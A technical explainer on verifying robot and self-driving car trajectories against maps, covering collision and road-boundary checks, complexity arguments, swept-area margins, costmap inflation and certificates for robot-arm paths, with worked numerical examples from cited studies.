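# Checking the planned trajectories of autonomous vehicles and robots against a map

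## Trajectories, maps and what a check needs

Motion planning is the part of robotics that works out how a machine should get from one place to another without hitting anything. A self-driving car divides the work among three kinds of program. Perception software estimates what is around the car, a planner uses that estimate and a map to plan the car's movement, and a controller works the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the plan. The planner makes a new plan several times a second. Delivery robots and factory arms divide the work similarly.

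Engineers used to write planners as explicit rules and search procedures, and they could trace a bad plan back to a line of code. Many planners are now neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a plan includes a particular swerve. The plan itself is easier to inspect because it is a short list of positions and times, which an ordinary program can compare with a map, a description of the vehicle and a written rule. Such a program is called a checker, and its result for one plan is called a verdict.

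### What a planner produces

A trajectory is the sequence of poses (positions with headings), each with a time, that a vehicle or robot plans to follow. In *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that scores planners on recorded driving, each planner outputs a sequence of future poses. *ReactDrive* (2026) gives the usual format as eight poses, half a second apart, covering the next four seconds, with distances measured from the car's current position. Each pose takes three numbers (forward distance, sideways distance and heading), so the plan is 24 numbers. For a car driving straight ahead at 10 metres per second, the poses are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40 metres ahead.

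The times in a trajectory matter as much as the places. Two trajectories can follow the same curve through a junction, but if one reaches the middle after two seconds and the other after four, only one of them might collide with a lorry coming from the left. For a robot arm, a list of joint angles replaces the pose. A machine's degrees of freedom are the number of independent quantities needed to specify its pose or joint angles. A car on flat ground has three, and an arm often has six or seven.

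*FlowR2A* (2026) describes how the NAVSIM software turns a plan of eight poses into a simulated drive. The software first fills in the gaps between the poses. A tracking controller then steers a simplified car with one front wheel and one rear wheel (the kinematic bicycle model) along the resulting curve. The simulation produces 41 states, a tenth of a second apart. These may differ from the plan because the simulated car can only turn as its model allows.

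A learned planner is a neural network trained to output trajectories. The simplest way to train one is imitation. Developers give the network a camera image from recorded driving and adjust the network until its eight poses resemble the next eight poses of the recorded car. *ReactDrive* trains its planners on targets of this kind. This training includes no explicit rules about kerbs or speed limits, so the network can learn to respect them only from how the recorded drivers drove.

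Learned planners vary widely in their internal design. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), which runs seventeen of them through the same simulated routes, includes networks that take in camera images and networks that receive the exact position of every object. Some represent lanes as lists of coordinates, others as a coloured picture seen from above. One describes the scene in words to a language model and reads the poses out of the reply. Sixteen of the seventeen nevertheless output a trajectory (the other outputs control commands directly), so a single checker could serve nearly all of them. A checker would be useful, since even the best of them finished only 69% of the routes without a disqualifying infraction.

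### What a map holds

Maps for cars record lanes, often as lanelets. A lanelet is a short stretch of lane, stored as a left and a right boundary line and the rules that apply there. Each lanelet also links to the lanelets before, after and beside it, so a program can follow a route through the network. *CommonRoad Drivability Checker* (Pek, Rusinov and colleagues) presents an open-source toolbox for testing planned motions. The toolbox joins the two lines of each lanelet into a polygon and combines the polygons into the drivable area, the part of the map on which the vehicle may drive.

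Besides lanes, maps include crosswalks, signals and speed limits. In the simulator behind *Bench2Drive-Plan*, speed limits exist only at scattered points, so the software gives each lane the median of the limits it finds near the lane's centre line. It uses regions marked on the road to work out which signal governs which lane. A "map fact" such as a lane's speed limit can therefore be an inference, even if the map is up to date.

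An indoor robot usually has no lanes to follow. Its map is often an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small squares and marks each one free, occupied or unknown. A room ten metres square has 40,000 cells if each cell is five centimetres wide. A robot arm needs a three-dimensional model of its surroundings, and Li (2018), in lecture slides for a motion planning course, describes two of the options. Engineers can represent objects with simple shapes such as boxes, which makes collision tests fast but usually overestimates the space the objects take up. They can also use voxels, small cubes in a three-dimensional grid, which capture more detail when the cubes are smaller.

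The machine also has a footprint, which is the area of ground its body covers at one moment or, for an arm, the volume it occupies. Most of what follows is about working out where the footprint is at each instant and what else is there.

### The five inputs of a check

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, define a verifier as a function from a context and a candidate behaviour to a score. The candidate here is a trajectory. The context is worth splitting up, because each part of it can be wrong separately:

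verdict = check(trajectory, map, machine model, assumptions about others, rule)

The machine model gives the vehicle's size, how sharply it can turn and how hard it can brake. The assumptions about others cover where the other road users are and what they might do next. The rule is the condition under test, written precisely enough for a program to evaluate.

*Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving* (Dinh, Romano and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial prototype of a checker that receives candidate trajectories along with perception data. For each point on a trajectory, the checker computes all the states that each nearby object could have reached by that time, given limits on the object's speed, acceleration and braking. It then uses safety rules to determine which limits apply to the vehicle's motion at that point, and returns a list of the limits that the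 trajectory violates.

Leave out any one input and the question has no answer. Take a car 1.8 metres wide that drives straight along a street at 10 metres per second, its centre line 1.2 metres from the kerb. A pedestrian is standing half a metre behind the kerb, 20 metres ahead. The rule is that the car stays on the road and touches nobody, and the assumption is that the pedestrian stays put. Half the car's width is 0.9 metres, which leaves 0.3 metres to the kerb and 0.8 metres to the pedestrian. The trajectory passes. Now withhold the inputs one at a time and fill each gap in two ways, both consistent with everything else:

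| Input left out | Filled in so that the trajectory passes | Filled in so that it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory | Centre line 1.2 m from the kerb | Centre line 0.8 m from the kerb: the car overhangs by 0.1 m |
| Map | Kerb 1.2 m from the centre line | Kerb 0.7 m from the centre line, where the road narrows |
| Machine model | Car 1.8 m wide | Van 2.5 m wide: it overhangs by 0.05 m |
| Assumptions about others | The pedestrian stands still | The pedestrian may walk at 1.5 m/s, and so cover 3 m in the two seconds before the car arrives |
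| Rule | Stay on the road and touch nobody | Keep to 30 km/h: the car is doing 36 |

In each of these cases, the verdict depends on a missing fact that more computing power cannot supply. A program that returns a verdict anyway has assumed that fact. A claim that a plan "passed a safety check" is incomplete unless it states all five inputs, and the assumptions about others are the easiest to leave out.

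### Soundness, completeness and the third verdict

A check is sound if it never passes a trajectory that breaks the rule, as long as its stated assumptions hold. It is complete if it passes every trajectory that keeps the rule. Each property is trivial to get alone: a checker that fails everything is sound, and one that passes everything is complete. (In the planning literature "complete" describes a planner that always finds a path where one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. That is a different property.)

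Soundness matters most for safety, and it is easy to lose. Suppose a checker tests only the eight poses of a plan. At 20 metres per second, the poses are 10 metres apart. If the car is 4.5 metres long, the checker never tests the 5.5 metres of road between one footprint and the next, so it would pass a trajectory that drives through a small car parked there. Pek and colleagues deal with this by testing a box that encloses two consecutive footprints.

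A checker becomes less complete when it replaces an exact shape with a simpler one. The smallest circle around a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has a radius of about 2.4 metres. On the street in the example, that circle reaches 1.2 metres past the kerb, although the car has 0.3 metres to spare. If the circle had stayed clear of the kerb, the checker could have passed the trajectory with certainty. Because the circle crosses the kerb, this test doesn't show whether the car does too, so the correct verdict at this point is "undecided". The checker can then test the exact rectangle.

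A check can therefore return pass, fail or undecided. "Undecided" also covers a grid cell marked unknown, or a computation that ran out of time. Many checkers on vehicles treat "undecided" as "fail", which keeps them sound but makes them reject some good plans. Wan and colleagues describe this effect in reachability-based trajectory design, a method that computes in advance everywhere a robot might end up while following a family of plans. The computed region is larger than the true one, so the method can reject a safe candidate. Too many rejections make a vehicle move too cautiously or stop altogether, which gives the operator a reason to loosen the check.

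The guarantee from a sound check holds only if the check's assumptions are true. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which uses a formal checker to check a language model's plans for robot tasks, limits its guarantee to the task description it was given and to a checker that applies that description correctly. Similarly, a sound trajectory check that relies on a false assumption about pedestrians can pass a plan that hits one.

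### The planner, the plan and the execution

"Verified" can refer to three quite different objects, and much confusion about safety claims comes from mixing them up.

The most ambitious target for verification is the planner itself, which requires a proof that its output keeps the rule for every input it could ever receive. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) reports that existing tools for proving properties of neural networks scale only to a few hundred neurons, while planners of the kind it studies often contain millions. The proof also needs a definition of the full set of possible inputs, and nobody has a mathematical description of all the images a camera could capture on a street.

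Checking a single plan avoids the problem, because the geometric check needs only the 24 numbers the network produced, not how it arrived at them. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) makes this the main argument for checking plans on the vehicle as it drives. The method suits AI-based software that engineers cannot trace and software that changes often. Because the safety case depends on the checker, developers can retrain the planner without redoing it.

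Execution is the motion that actually happens. Wind, worn tyres and small errors in the estimated position all push the car off its plan. Nath and colleagues make it feasible to prove that execution is safe by holding the plan fixed. They train a small network, of at most about a hundred neurons, only to keep the robot close to a given plan. They then let the starting position and the disturbances vary within set ranges and compute, for each time step, a box that contains every state the robot could be in. If all the boxes lie inside the safe region and the last lies inside the goal, the robot will carry out that plan safely under any disturbance in the range. The proof does not involve the large network that proposed the plan. An older tool, *APEX* (O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues, 2016), aims to cover more of the chain. It analyses a vehicle's high-level decisions together with its trajectory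 planning and the resulting motion, while allowing for errors in the estimated state. However, its planner was a conventional one with no large network.

A filter on a planner's commands can cover every plan without anyone examining how the planner works. Wan and colleagues describe filters that monitor each command and override any that would take the machine out of a region known to be safe. If the mathematical model of the machine is exact, the proof behind such a filter holds for every trajectory the model allows. Several recent filters replace a hard-to-compute part of the proof with a neural network, and the guarantee then no longer holds unless someone verifies that network too.

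A pass applies only to the plan that was checked. The next plan is due a fraction of a second later, and if it fails, the vehicle needs something else to do. In the architecture of Dinh and colleagues, it falls back on a library of emergency manoeuvres. A plan can also pass formal verification while relying on stale perception or an incomplete list of conditions, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of safety in robot manipulation, points out. And unless the check allowed for tracking error, a pass covers only the planned path, not the path the car actually drives.

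### Why checking is easier than finding

A planner has to find a trajectory among infinitely many, while a checker only has to test the one it receives. Complexity theory, the study of how computing effort grows with problem size, formalizes this difference.

In 1979 John Reif proved that the general motion planning problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in that class, and every known method for solving one takes exponential time in the worst case. LaValle's *Lower bounds for motion planning* describes Reif's proof, which uses a machine with many dangling parts that has to move through a system of tunnels, arranged so that getting through amounts to running a computer program. John Canny later showed that the problem is also in PSPACE. Much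 simpler motion problems can be this hard too. In Push-1, an agent moves around a grid and can push one block at a time. *Push-1 is PSPACE-complete, and the automated verification of motion planning gadgets* (DeStefano and Liang, 2025) proves that deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of degrees of freedom. Solovey (2020) notes in *Complexity of Planning* that describing even one connected piece of the space of collision-free positions can take roughly n^d elements, where n measures how complicated the obstacles are and d is the number of degrees of freedom. If n is 100, that is roughly a million elements for a machine with three degrees of freedom and a trillion for one with six.

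Testing a given path never requires that description. LaValle (2006), in the section *Collision Detection* of *Planning Algorithms*, gives a simple argument. Suppose the robot is at least c metres from the nearest obstacle. Then it can make any movement that shifts no point of its body by c metres or more, and it cannot hit anything on the way. For a vehicle that moves by Δx and Δy and turns by an angle Δθ, it is enough that

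|Δx| + |Δy| + r|Δθ| < c,

where r is the distance from the centre of rotation to the farthest point of the body. The checker measures the clearance, takes a step of permitted size, and measures again. A straight 40-metre path with a clearance of 0.3 metres needs about 134 measurements, and a path twice as long needs twice as many. The method is sound, with no gaps between the samples. It struggles only where the clearance shrinks towards zero and the steps shrink with it.

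Measured checking times are short. Pek and colleagues tested 1,000 trajectories of 20 states each for collisions in 79 traffic scenarios. Testing all 1,000 took 8.9 milliseconds on average on one processor core. Testing whether a vehicle could physically follow a trajectory took 1.95 milliseconds per trajectory, about 200 times as long as a collision test, because the program has to reconstruct the steering and acceleration behind every step. On a chip built for cars, the checker of Dinh and colleagues took under 40 milliseconds to check a five-second trajectory among 30 obstacles, and the time grew in proportion to the number of obstacles.

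Reif's theorem has limited relevance to cars, because it needs a machine whose number of joints can grow without limit, and a car has three degrees of freedom. For any fixed number of degrees of freedom, planning among stationary obstacles takes polynomial time. LaValle remarks that this formally makes planning efficient for any robot with up to 2^1000 degrees of freedom, but that the result has no practical value. Moving obstacles can make planning hard even when the number is fixed. Reif and Sharir, in *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, proved that steering a single disc with a speed limit through three-dimensional space is PSPACE-hard when the obstacles rotate. They also found a polynomial method for a polygon that slides in the plane among a fixed number of steadily drifting obstacles. Street traffic matches neither case exactly. For a car, finding a trajectory is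 harder than checking one mostly for the practical reason that a planner has to consider many candidates in the time it takes to drive a few metres, while a checker has to consider only one.

The advantage also depends on the plan being short. *Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning* (Demaine, 2018) separates puzzles whose solutions stay reasonably short from puzzles whose solutions can be exponentially long. A checker cannot read an exponentially long plan in reasonable time, but a four-second trajectory with eight poses is far too short for this to be a problem.

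Many possible futures are a more serious problem on the road. Ten vehicles with three options each have 59,049 joint futures. If the options are independent, a checker needs only thirty tests, because a fixed trajectory hits something in one of the joint futures exactly when it hits one vehicle in one of that vehicle's own futures. This shortcut doesn't work for checking whether the car has a safe reply to whatever the others do, because the checker then has to search for replies, which is the hard part. Demaine's results show the same jump in difficulty. Hard puzzles with short solutions are NP-complete for a single player but PSPACE-complete, which theorists believe is harder, when an opponent also moves.

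A checker loses most of its advantage over the planner if it must confirm that a trajectory is optimal, because that depends on all the trajectories the planner did not choose. Checking whether a trajectory crosses a kerb doesn't require considering those alternatives. Solovey reports that even finding the shortest path for a vehicle with a limited turning rate among stationary obstacles is NP-hard, so a checker that confirmed optimality by computing the best path itself would have to solve the planner's problem again.

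### Four questions

Calling a plan "valid" can mean that the machine can follow it, that it is safe, that it is lawful or that it is good. Existing tools combine these criteria differently. Pek and colleagues call a motion drivable if it avoids collisions, stays on the road and suits the vehicle. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a decision-making system for automated vehicles in which one verifier checks both vehicle limits and traffic rules, and another checks whether a backup manoeuvre would avoid other road users whatever they might do.

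Almost any combination of answers is possible. If the pedestrian in the example stays put, the car can follow its plan to pass at 36 km/h without harming anyone, but the plan is illegal in a 30 km/h zone. A plan to stay stopped at a green light with a clear road ahead is safe but useless. *SafeInferCom* has a separate label for robot plans that are executable and safe but don't reach the goal.

The questions also need different inputs. Whether the car can follow a plan depends mainly on the machine model, and whether the plan is safe depends mainly on the assumptions about others. Checking whether it is lawful requires the signals and speed limits in the map, and a version of the traffic code that a program can evaluate. Judging whether it is good requires something to compare it with. Before any of that, the footprint has to fit inside the free space on the map, which is the test a program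 can carry out most exactly.

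## Checking that a trajectory stays inside the mapped free space

Whether a car's footprint fits inside the free space on its map is a question of geometry, and Pek and colleagues define it in one line. Let D be the drivable area, the union of all the lanelet polygons, and let occ(x(t)) be the footprint of the car in its planned state x(t). The trajectory complies with the road if

occ(x(t)) ⊂ D at every time t in the plan.

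An equivalent condition uses the ground outside the road. Write Dᶜ for the complement of D, meaning every point that belongs to no lanelet. The footprint lies inside D exactly when it has no point in common with Dᶜ:

occ(x(t)) ∩ Dᶜ = ∅ at every time t in the plan.

This second version has the same form as a collision test, which checks that the footprint never shares a point with the ground that obstacles occupy. For a parked car or a bollard, that ground stays the same throughout the plan. A program that can detect a collision with a parked car can therefore also detect a car leaving the road, as long as its input represents the off-road ground as a set of obstacles.

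The union matters whenever a car changes lanes. Halfway through, the car is partly in each of two lanelets and wholly in neither, so a program that looked for a single lanelet containing the footprint would fail every lane change. It also matters that the definition covers the whole footprint. All four corners of a car can be on the road while the tip of a traffic island pokes in between the front two. (D includes the lanelets for oncoming traffic, so a car on the wrong side of the street passes this check. Traffic law has to deal with that.)

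### Two algorithms for the road boundary

The CommonRoad Drivability Checker, a toolbox by Pek and colleagues, can test road compliance by checking either that the vehicle stays within the road or that it does not overlap the area outside it. Both methods enclose each pair of consecutive footprints in a rectangle, so a trajectory of 20 states becomes 19 rectangles.

The inside method, occupancy inclusion, subtracts the road from the rectangle and checks whether anything is left. The software lays a uniform grid over the map and cuts the drivable area into pieces, one per grid cell. For each rectangle, it finds the cells that the rectangle touches and subtracts the road in those cells, one cell at a time. The rectangle passes as soon as nothing is left. For example, if a rectangle covers 12 square metres and touches two cells, and the road in the first removes 7 square metres and the road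 in the second removes 4.8, the remaining 0.2 square metres are off the road and the trajectory fails. The method needs no extra model of the surroundings, but it slows down on complex junctions, where the road polygons have many vertices.

The outside method models the off-road ground as obstacles. That ground has no outer limit, so the software can store only part of it. A trajectory that starts beyond the stored part touches no obstacle and passes the check even though it is off the road. The method therefore assumes that the car starts on the road.

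One version divides the space between the road and a large box around the map into triangles. Curved kerbs produce many thin triangles, which slow the computation and cause rounding errors, so the software first removes unnecessary vertices from the lanelet outlines and sets a minimum angle for the triangles. Removing vertices can move the boundary slightly, so a strictly sound check would have to add that shift to its safety margin.

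The other version models only the edge of the road. It merges the lanelets, extracts the outer contour and the contours of any holes, and places a thin rectangle along every line segment. In the published example, these rectangles are a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Rectangles this thin work only because the check joins consecutive footprints, so a joined shape that begins on the road and ends off it has to cross the boundary. Each rectangle also covers a thin strip of the road, so this version can fail a car that only just touches the edge.

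Pek and colleagues timed all three on the same scenarios and trajectories as their collision tests. The averages were:

| Method | Shapes per map | Time to create the shapes | Time to check 1,000 trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupancy inclusion | 31.5 | 17.5 ms | 86.6 ms |
| Triangles outside the road | 517 | 82.2 ms | 18.8 ms |
| Rectangles along the edge | 149.2 | 3.5 ms | 8.1 ms |

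Even the slowest method takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per trajectory, so the difference in speed hardly matters for a learned planner that outputs one plan at a time. Occupancy inclusion is attractive for such a planner because it avoids the approximations in the other two methods. Speed matters more for a planner that generates thousands of candidates and discards most of them.

### The swinging corner and the shortened bend

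Treating the car as a point and moving the kerb inwards by half the car's width gives a reliable check only on a straight road. In a bend, the point can stay inside the shifted boundary while part of the car mounts the actual kerb.

Take a car whose rear axle has its midpoint on a circle of radius 8 metres. The rear wheels do not steer, so the centre of the circle lies on the line through the rear axle. The car is 1.9 metres wide, and its front bumper is 3.8 metres ahead of the rear axle. Seen from the centre of the circle, the outer front corner is 8 + 0.95 = 8.95 metres out and 3.8 metres forward, so its distance from the centre is

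√(8.95² + 3.8²) ≈ 9.72 metres.

The shortcut puts the outermost part of the car at 8.95 metres, which is 0.77 metres too small. If the lane is 3 metres wide and centred on the path of the rear axle, its outer edge is at 9.5 metres. The car therefore appears to have 55 centimetres to spare when its front corner is actually 22 centimetres over the edge. On a gentler bend with a radius of 50 metres, the error for the same car is only 14 centimetres, so a test on main roads could easily miss it. A check of the full footprint places the car's corner correctly without special handling.

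The second error comes from the spacing of the waypoints. Suppose a car drives round a bend of radius 12 metres at 5 metres per second, and its plan has one pose per second. The waypoints are 5 metres apart. If the checker joins them with straight lines, the middle of each line is

12 − √(12² − 2.5²) ≈ 0.26 metres

from the true arc, on the inner side of the bend. The checker then sees 26 centimetres more room on the outside than the car has, which is the side where the front corner swings out too. Halving the spacing cuts the error to about a quarter, or 6.5 centimetres.

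### Between one pose and the next

The definitions require the footprint to stay inside the free space at every time, but a program that tests single poses tests only finitely many of them, so it can miss the footprint leaving the free space between two samples. Guthrie (2023), in *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance*, points out that a planner can make this worse. Many planners search for the optimal trajectory under a list of constraints. If the constraints apply only at sampled times, the optimal trajectory may cut a corner or pass through a thin wall between two samples. Game programmers call the second case tunnelling, after fast bullets that pass through walls between frames. Testing such a plan at the same sampled times would not detect either problem.

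More samples shrink the gap but don't close it. It is better to test a shape that covers the movement between two poses. An obvious candidate is the convex hull of the two footprints, which is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around both. Guthrie proves that the hull is exactly the area the vehicle sweeps if it moves in a straight line without turning.

A turning vehicle sweeps outside the hull. In the bend example, the front corner moves along an arc of radius 9.72 metres, while the hull joins the ends of that arc with a straight line. The corner extends 2 centimetres outside the hull if consecutive poses are 1 metre apart along the rear axle's path, and 30 centimetres if they are 4 metres apart. Guthrie enlarges the hull by a margin that depends on the vehicle's state and steering and ideally shrinks to zero when the vehicle drives straight, but someone still has to supply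 a margin large enough for the particular vehicle.

The rectangle in the CommonRoad toolbox is larger than the hull and often covers the bulge, but it also covers ground that the car never touches, so the check rejects some good plans. The rectangle doesn't guarantee coverage either. If a square robot with 1-metre sides turns 90 degrees on the spot between two samples, its first and last footprints are identical, so the tightest rectangle around them is the same square. Halfway through the turn, the robot's corners stick out of that square by 21 centimetres.

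*ColNav* (Sudha, Hatledal and Coates, 2026), which tests a robot's whole planned motion for collisions in one query, gives a formula that helps size a safety margin. When a body turns by an angle θ, a point at distance r from its centre moves by at most 2r·sin(θ/2). For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a heading error of two degrees moves the corners by about 8 centimetres. *ColNav*'s guarantee also assumes that the software divides a curved path finely enough to make the error between points negligible compared with the safety margin. With a margin of 30 centimetres, the 26-centimetre error in the bend would violate that assumption.

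Another approach compares the robot's movement with its clearance, so it needs no model of the swept area. LaValle's rule allows any movement smaller than the clearance at the starting pose. *ART-TEB* (2025), a trajectory planner for mobile robots in cluttered spaces, also uses the clearance at the next pose. If some point of the robot touched an obstacle between the two poses, it would have to travel at least the first clearance to reach the obstacle and at least the second clearance to get from there to the next pose. There is therefore no collision if no point of the robot can travel as far as the two clearances added together. With 30 centimetres of clearance at each pose, one test covers any movement shorter than 60 centimetres. To speed up the calculation, ART-TEB replaces the robot's outline with the smallest circle around it, which removes most of a long, narrow robot's clearance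 in a corridor.

### Mobile robots on a grid

Many indoor robots check their plans against an occupancy grid, and their software does much of the computation before any plan arrives. *Inflation Costmap Plugin*, a documentation page for the widely used robot software ROS, describes how the software marks the cells that contain an obstacle and then spreads a cost outwards from them. A planner can then estimate much of the collision risk by looking up the single cell under the robot's centre.

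Two radii determine what the software can conclude from that cell. The inscribed radius is that of the largest circle around the robot's centre that fits inside the footprint, and the circumscribed radius is that of the smallest such circle that contains the footprint. For a robot 60 centimetres long and 40 centimetres wide, they are 20 and 36 centimetres. If the nearest obstacle is less than 20 centimetres from the centre, the robot is in collision whichever way it faces, and the check fails. If the obstacle is more than 36 centimetres away, the robot is clear whichever way it faces, and the check passes. Between those distances, the result is undecided because it depends on the heading. The software runs a slower test only in this range, tracing the footprint over the grid.

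Operators can skip the second stage without noticing. *Inflation Layer Parameters*, part of the documentation for Nav2, the navigation software for the newer ROS 2, describes the inscribed-radius test as a first-order check, even for robots that are not round. According to Nav2's *costmap 2d*, the function that decides whether a path is still valid does full collision checking if the operator has entered a footprint polygon, but the default is an empty list. If the centre of the 60-by-40 robot is 25 centimetres from a wall, the inscribed-radius test finds no collision, yet turning to face the wall would put the robot's front 5 centimetres inside it. The polygon can also go out of date, for instance when the robot picks up a pallet, and Nav2 lets other programs replace it while the robot runs.

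*Search-based Motion Planning for Quadrotors using Linear Quadratic Minimum Time Control* (2017) checks a drone's curved path on a grid map by testing points no farther apart than the width of a cell. The paper acknowledges that this can miss a cell if the curve only clips it. A program can avoid this by checking every cell the curve enters, or by adding a cell's width to the obstacle inflation.

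Recent work aims at proofs that cover the whole movement of robots that are not round. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents GeoDiff, a planner that returns a motion only with a certificate, a record that a separate verifier can check against the original task. The certificate covers the robot's full body along the whole path, its ability to brake, and a final stop inside the goal. On 270 tasks made from BARN, a public set of cluttered test maps, GeoDiff certified 202 with a 5-centimetre stopping tolerance, compared with three for the authors' earlier type of certificate.

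The other experiment used 139 tasks based on floor plans. The most successful outside planner found routes for 119 of them, but the software could turn only 13 of those routes into certified motions. GeoDiff certified 61. A route that avoids every obstacle can still go uncertified because it fails the stopping requirement or the 15-second time limit runs out.

Zheng and colleagues also show that a checker can overestimate the effect of position errors. If the robot and an obstacle share the same error, such as a shift that moves both on the map, the distance between them does not change. In their one-dimensional example, the robot and an obstacle are nominally 1 unit apart. A shared error moves both by up to 0.3, and separate errors change the gap by up to 0.15, so the true gap is at least 0.85. A checker that treats the shared error as two independent errors can guarantee a gap of only 0.25,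 and might reject a doorway that the robot fits through. The 0.85 bound is valid only if the shared errors have the same physical cause.

### Arms and their joint angles

A robot arm needs a different kind of map, called its configuration space, which has one dimension per joint. Each point in this space fixes the position of every link. A shelf in the room becomes the region containing all combinations of joint angles at which some part of the arm touches the shelf. A path is collision-free if it stays out of all such regions. This check covers the whole arm, so it detects a collision when the gripper enters a shelf cleanly but the elbow hits the edge.

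This space is too large to store as a grid. For a seven-joint arm whose joints all turn full circle, a grid with five-degree spacing would need about ten trillion cells. Software therefore usually tests configurations one at a time. It calculates where the joint angles put each link and checks for overlaps with a three-dimensional model of the room. Each test takes microseconds, so most planners check a movement by testing many configurations along it.

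Some planners use a rough equivalent of a lanelet map instead. They fill the free part of configuration space with overlapping convex regions, then look for the shortest path that stays inside them. Researchers describe the path as collision-free by construction, which is true if the regions contain no collisions. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested that condition in *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets*. The usual software accepts a region once enough random samples inside it are collision-free. Its default settings require about 300 such samples and aim for 95% confidence that at most 1% of the region is in collision, so an accepted region can still contain some collisions.

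Random samples of the free space are a poor guide to how often a planner's chosen paths collide. In a scene with two arms and 14 joints, 3.2% of the samples drawn where regions meet were in collision. Yet on 18 of 29 pick-and-place tasks, the planner returned a path that drove the arms through the shelves, by up to 91 millimetres, and reported success each time. The undetected collisions lie mostly along the edges of the regions, and the shortest paths run close to obstacles, so a planner searching for a short path is likely to choose one that collides.

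Applying stricter criteria to the regions didn't help. With a tolerance ten times lower and no exceptions, the software accepted only 47 of 222 regions, and no two of them touched, so a planner could not plan a path from one to another. Xie and Alanwar concluded that it is better to keep the imperfect regions and check the planned path.

### Certificates for a whole path

Xie and Alanwar's check applies the clearance rule to joint angles. The program measures the smallest distance between any two bodies that could collide, and assumes that this distance shrinks by at most 6 metres per radian as the joints turn, which is a cautious limit. A clearance of 6 centimetres therefore allows a step of 0.01 radians before the next measurement. A typical path took about 200 measurements of 2.3 milliseconds each, or just under half a second in total.

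When it used this check, their planner returned certified paths for 15 of the 29 tasks and no path for the other 14. For 13 of those 14, other planner runs had found a path that passed the certificate, so a task may be possible even when the planner returns no path. Xie and Alanwar also tried a classical planner that tests its movements every 0.03 radians. It found a path that passed its own test for every task, but only 45% of its smoothed paths passed the certificate. Some of the rest may have been safe but too close to an obstacle to certify.

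Clearance methods use worst-case bounds on every movement, a drawback that matters most in tight spaces. *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* (Amice, Werner and Tedrake, 2023) uses algebra to avoid these bounds. Two convex bodies are apart exactly when a flat plane fits between them, and that plane may have to move as the arm moves. For each pair of bodies that could collide, the method therefore looks for a plane whose position and tilt are polynomials in time and that keeps one body on each side throughout the movement.

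To compute this, Amice and colleagues describe each joint by the tangent of half its angle. The position of any point on the arm is then a ratio of polynomials, and the point stays on its side of the plane if a certain polynomial stays positive between t = 0 and t = 1. A polynomial in one variable is non-negative on an interval exactly when it can be written in a certain form built from sums of squares, and a standard optimisation program can search for that form. If the program finds it, the resulting formula proves that the polynomial is non-negative on the whole interval.

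A simplified example shows why this is better than sampling. Suppose the height of an elbow above a shelf edge, in metres, is t² − t + 0.24 as t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 the heights are 0.24, 0.018, 0.018 and 0.24, so all four samples pass. But the expression equals (t − 0.5)² − 0.01, so at t = 0.5 the elbow is a centimetre inside the shelf. If the last term were 0.26, the expression would equal (t − 0.5)² + 0.01. Because a square is never negative, this would prove without sampling that the elbow clears the shelf by at least a centimetre throughout the movement.

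Amice and colleagues tested the method on two arms with twelve joints in total, reaching into a shelf. The planner built a tree of 105 short movements, sampling 100 points along each, and the scene had 246 pairs of bodies that could collide. The method certified 31 movements as safe. The researchers then tested 100,000 points on each of the other 74 and found collisions in 72, leaving two undecided. Certifying the final plan took 1.2 seconds on a laptop, and certifying the whole tree took 31.5 seconds. In a second test, a seven-joint arm followed two smooth plans that differed by at most 20 millimetres. The method certified all thirty pieces of the safe plan in 9 seconds and rejected exactly the two pieces of the other plan that touched a shelf.

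The method can leave a safe plan uncertified, as may have happened with the two undecided movements, but it cannot certify a colliding one if the models of the arm and the room are right. Its main practical drawback is that plans have to be polynomials in the half-angle tangents, which badly distort movements near 180 degrees. Amice and colleagues also considered the method too slow to replace sampling inside a planner, which may check thousands of movements.

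*LARC* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser proof but is faster and takes a more common kind of input, joint positions and speeds at a series of waypoints joined by cubic curves. The method encloses each link in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) at the midpoint of a time interval. It then enlarges the capsule by the farthest distance any part of the link could travel in half the interval. If every enlarged capsule stays more than 10 millimetres from the obstacles, the whole interval is safe. Otherwise, the method cuts the interval in half and tests each half, up to nine times.

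Suppose a single joint turns at up to 0.5 radians per second and the farthest point of the link is 0.6 metres from its axis, so that point moves at up to 30 centimetres per second. If the capsule stays 5 centimetres from a shelf throughout a one-second movement, the first test has to add 15 centimetres and is inconclusive. Testing each half-second adds 7.5 centimetres, which is still too much. Testing each quarter-second adds 3.75 centimetres, or 4.75 with the 1-centimetre margin, so all four quarters pass. The method needs seven tests in total, but would need only one if the shelf were 20 centimetres away.

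Feng and colleagues' method certified 112 of 160 simulated trajectories of a six-joint arm, with a median time of 82 milliseconds. Dividing every trajectory into 512 equal intervals gave the same results but took about ten times as long. A separate collision checker, sampling 250 times a second, found collisions in 21 trajectories, none of which the method had certified. The method also did not certify 27 of the 139 trajectories in which the checker found no collisions. Feng and colleagues count these as overcautious rejections, which is probably right for most of them, although a sampled check can't prove that a trajectory is clear. Among the trajectories from an ordinary planner, this share was higher, at 22 of 80, so a robot that discarded every uncertified plan would have lost more than a quarter of them.

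The proof covers only stationary obstacles and does not rule out collisions between parts of the arm. It also does not account for tracking error, so the real arm is safe only if its motors can follow the planned curve to within the margin.

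## Checking that the vehicle or robot can physically follow the plan

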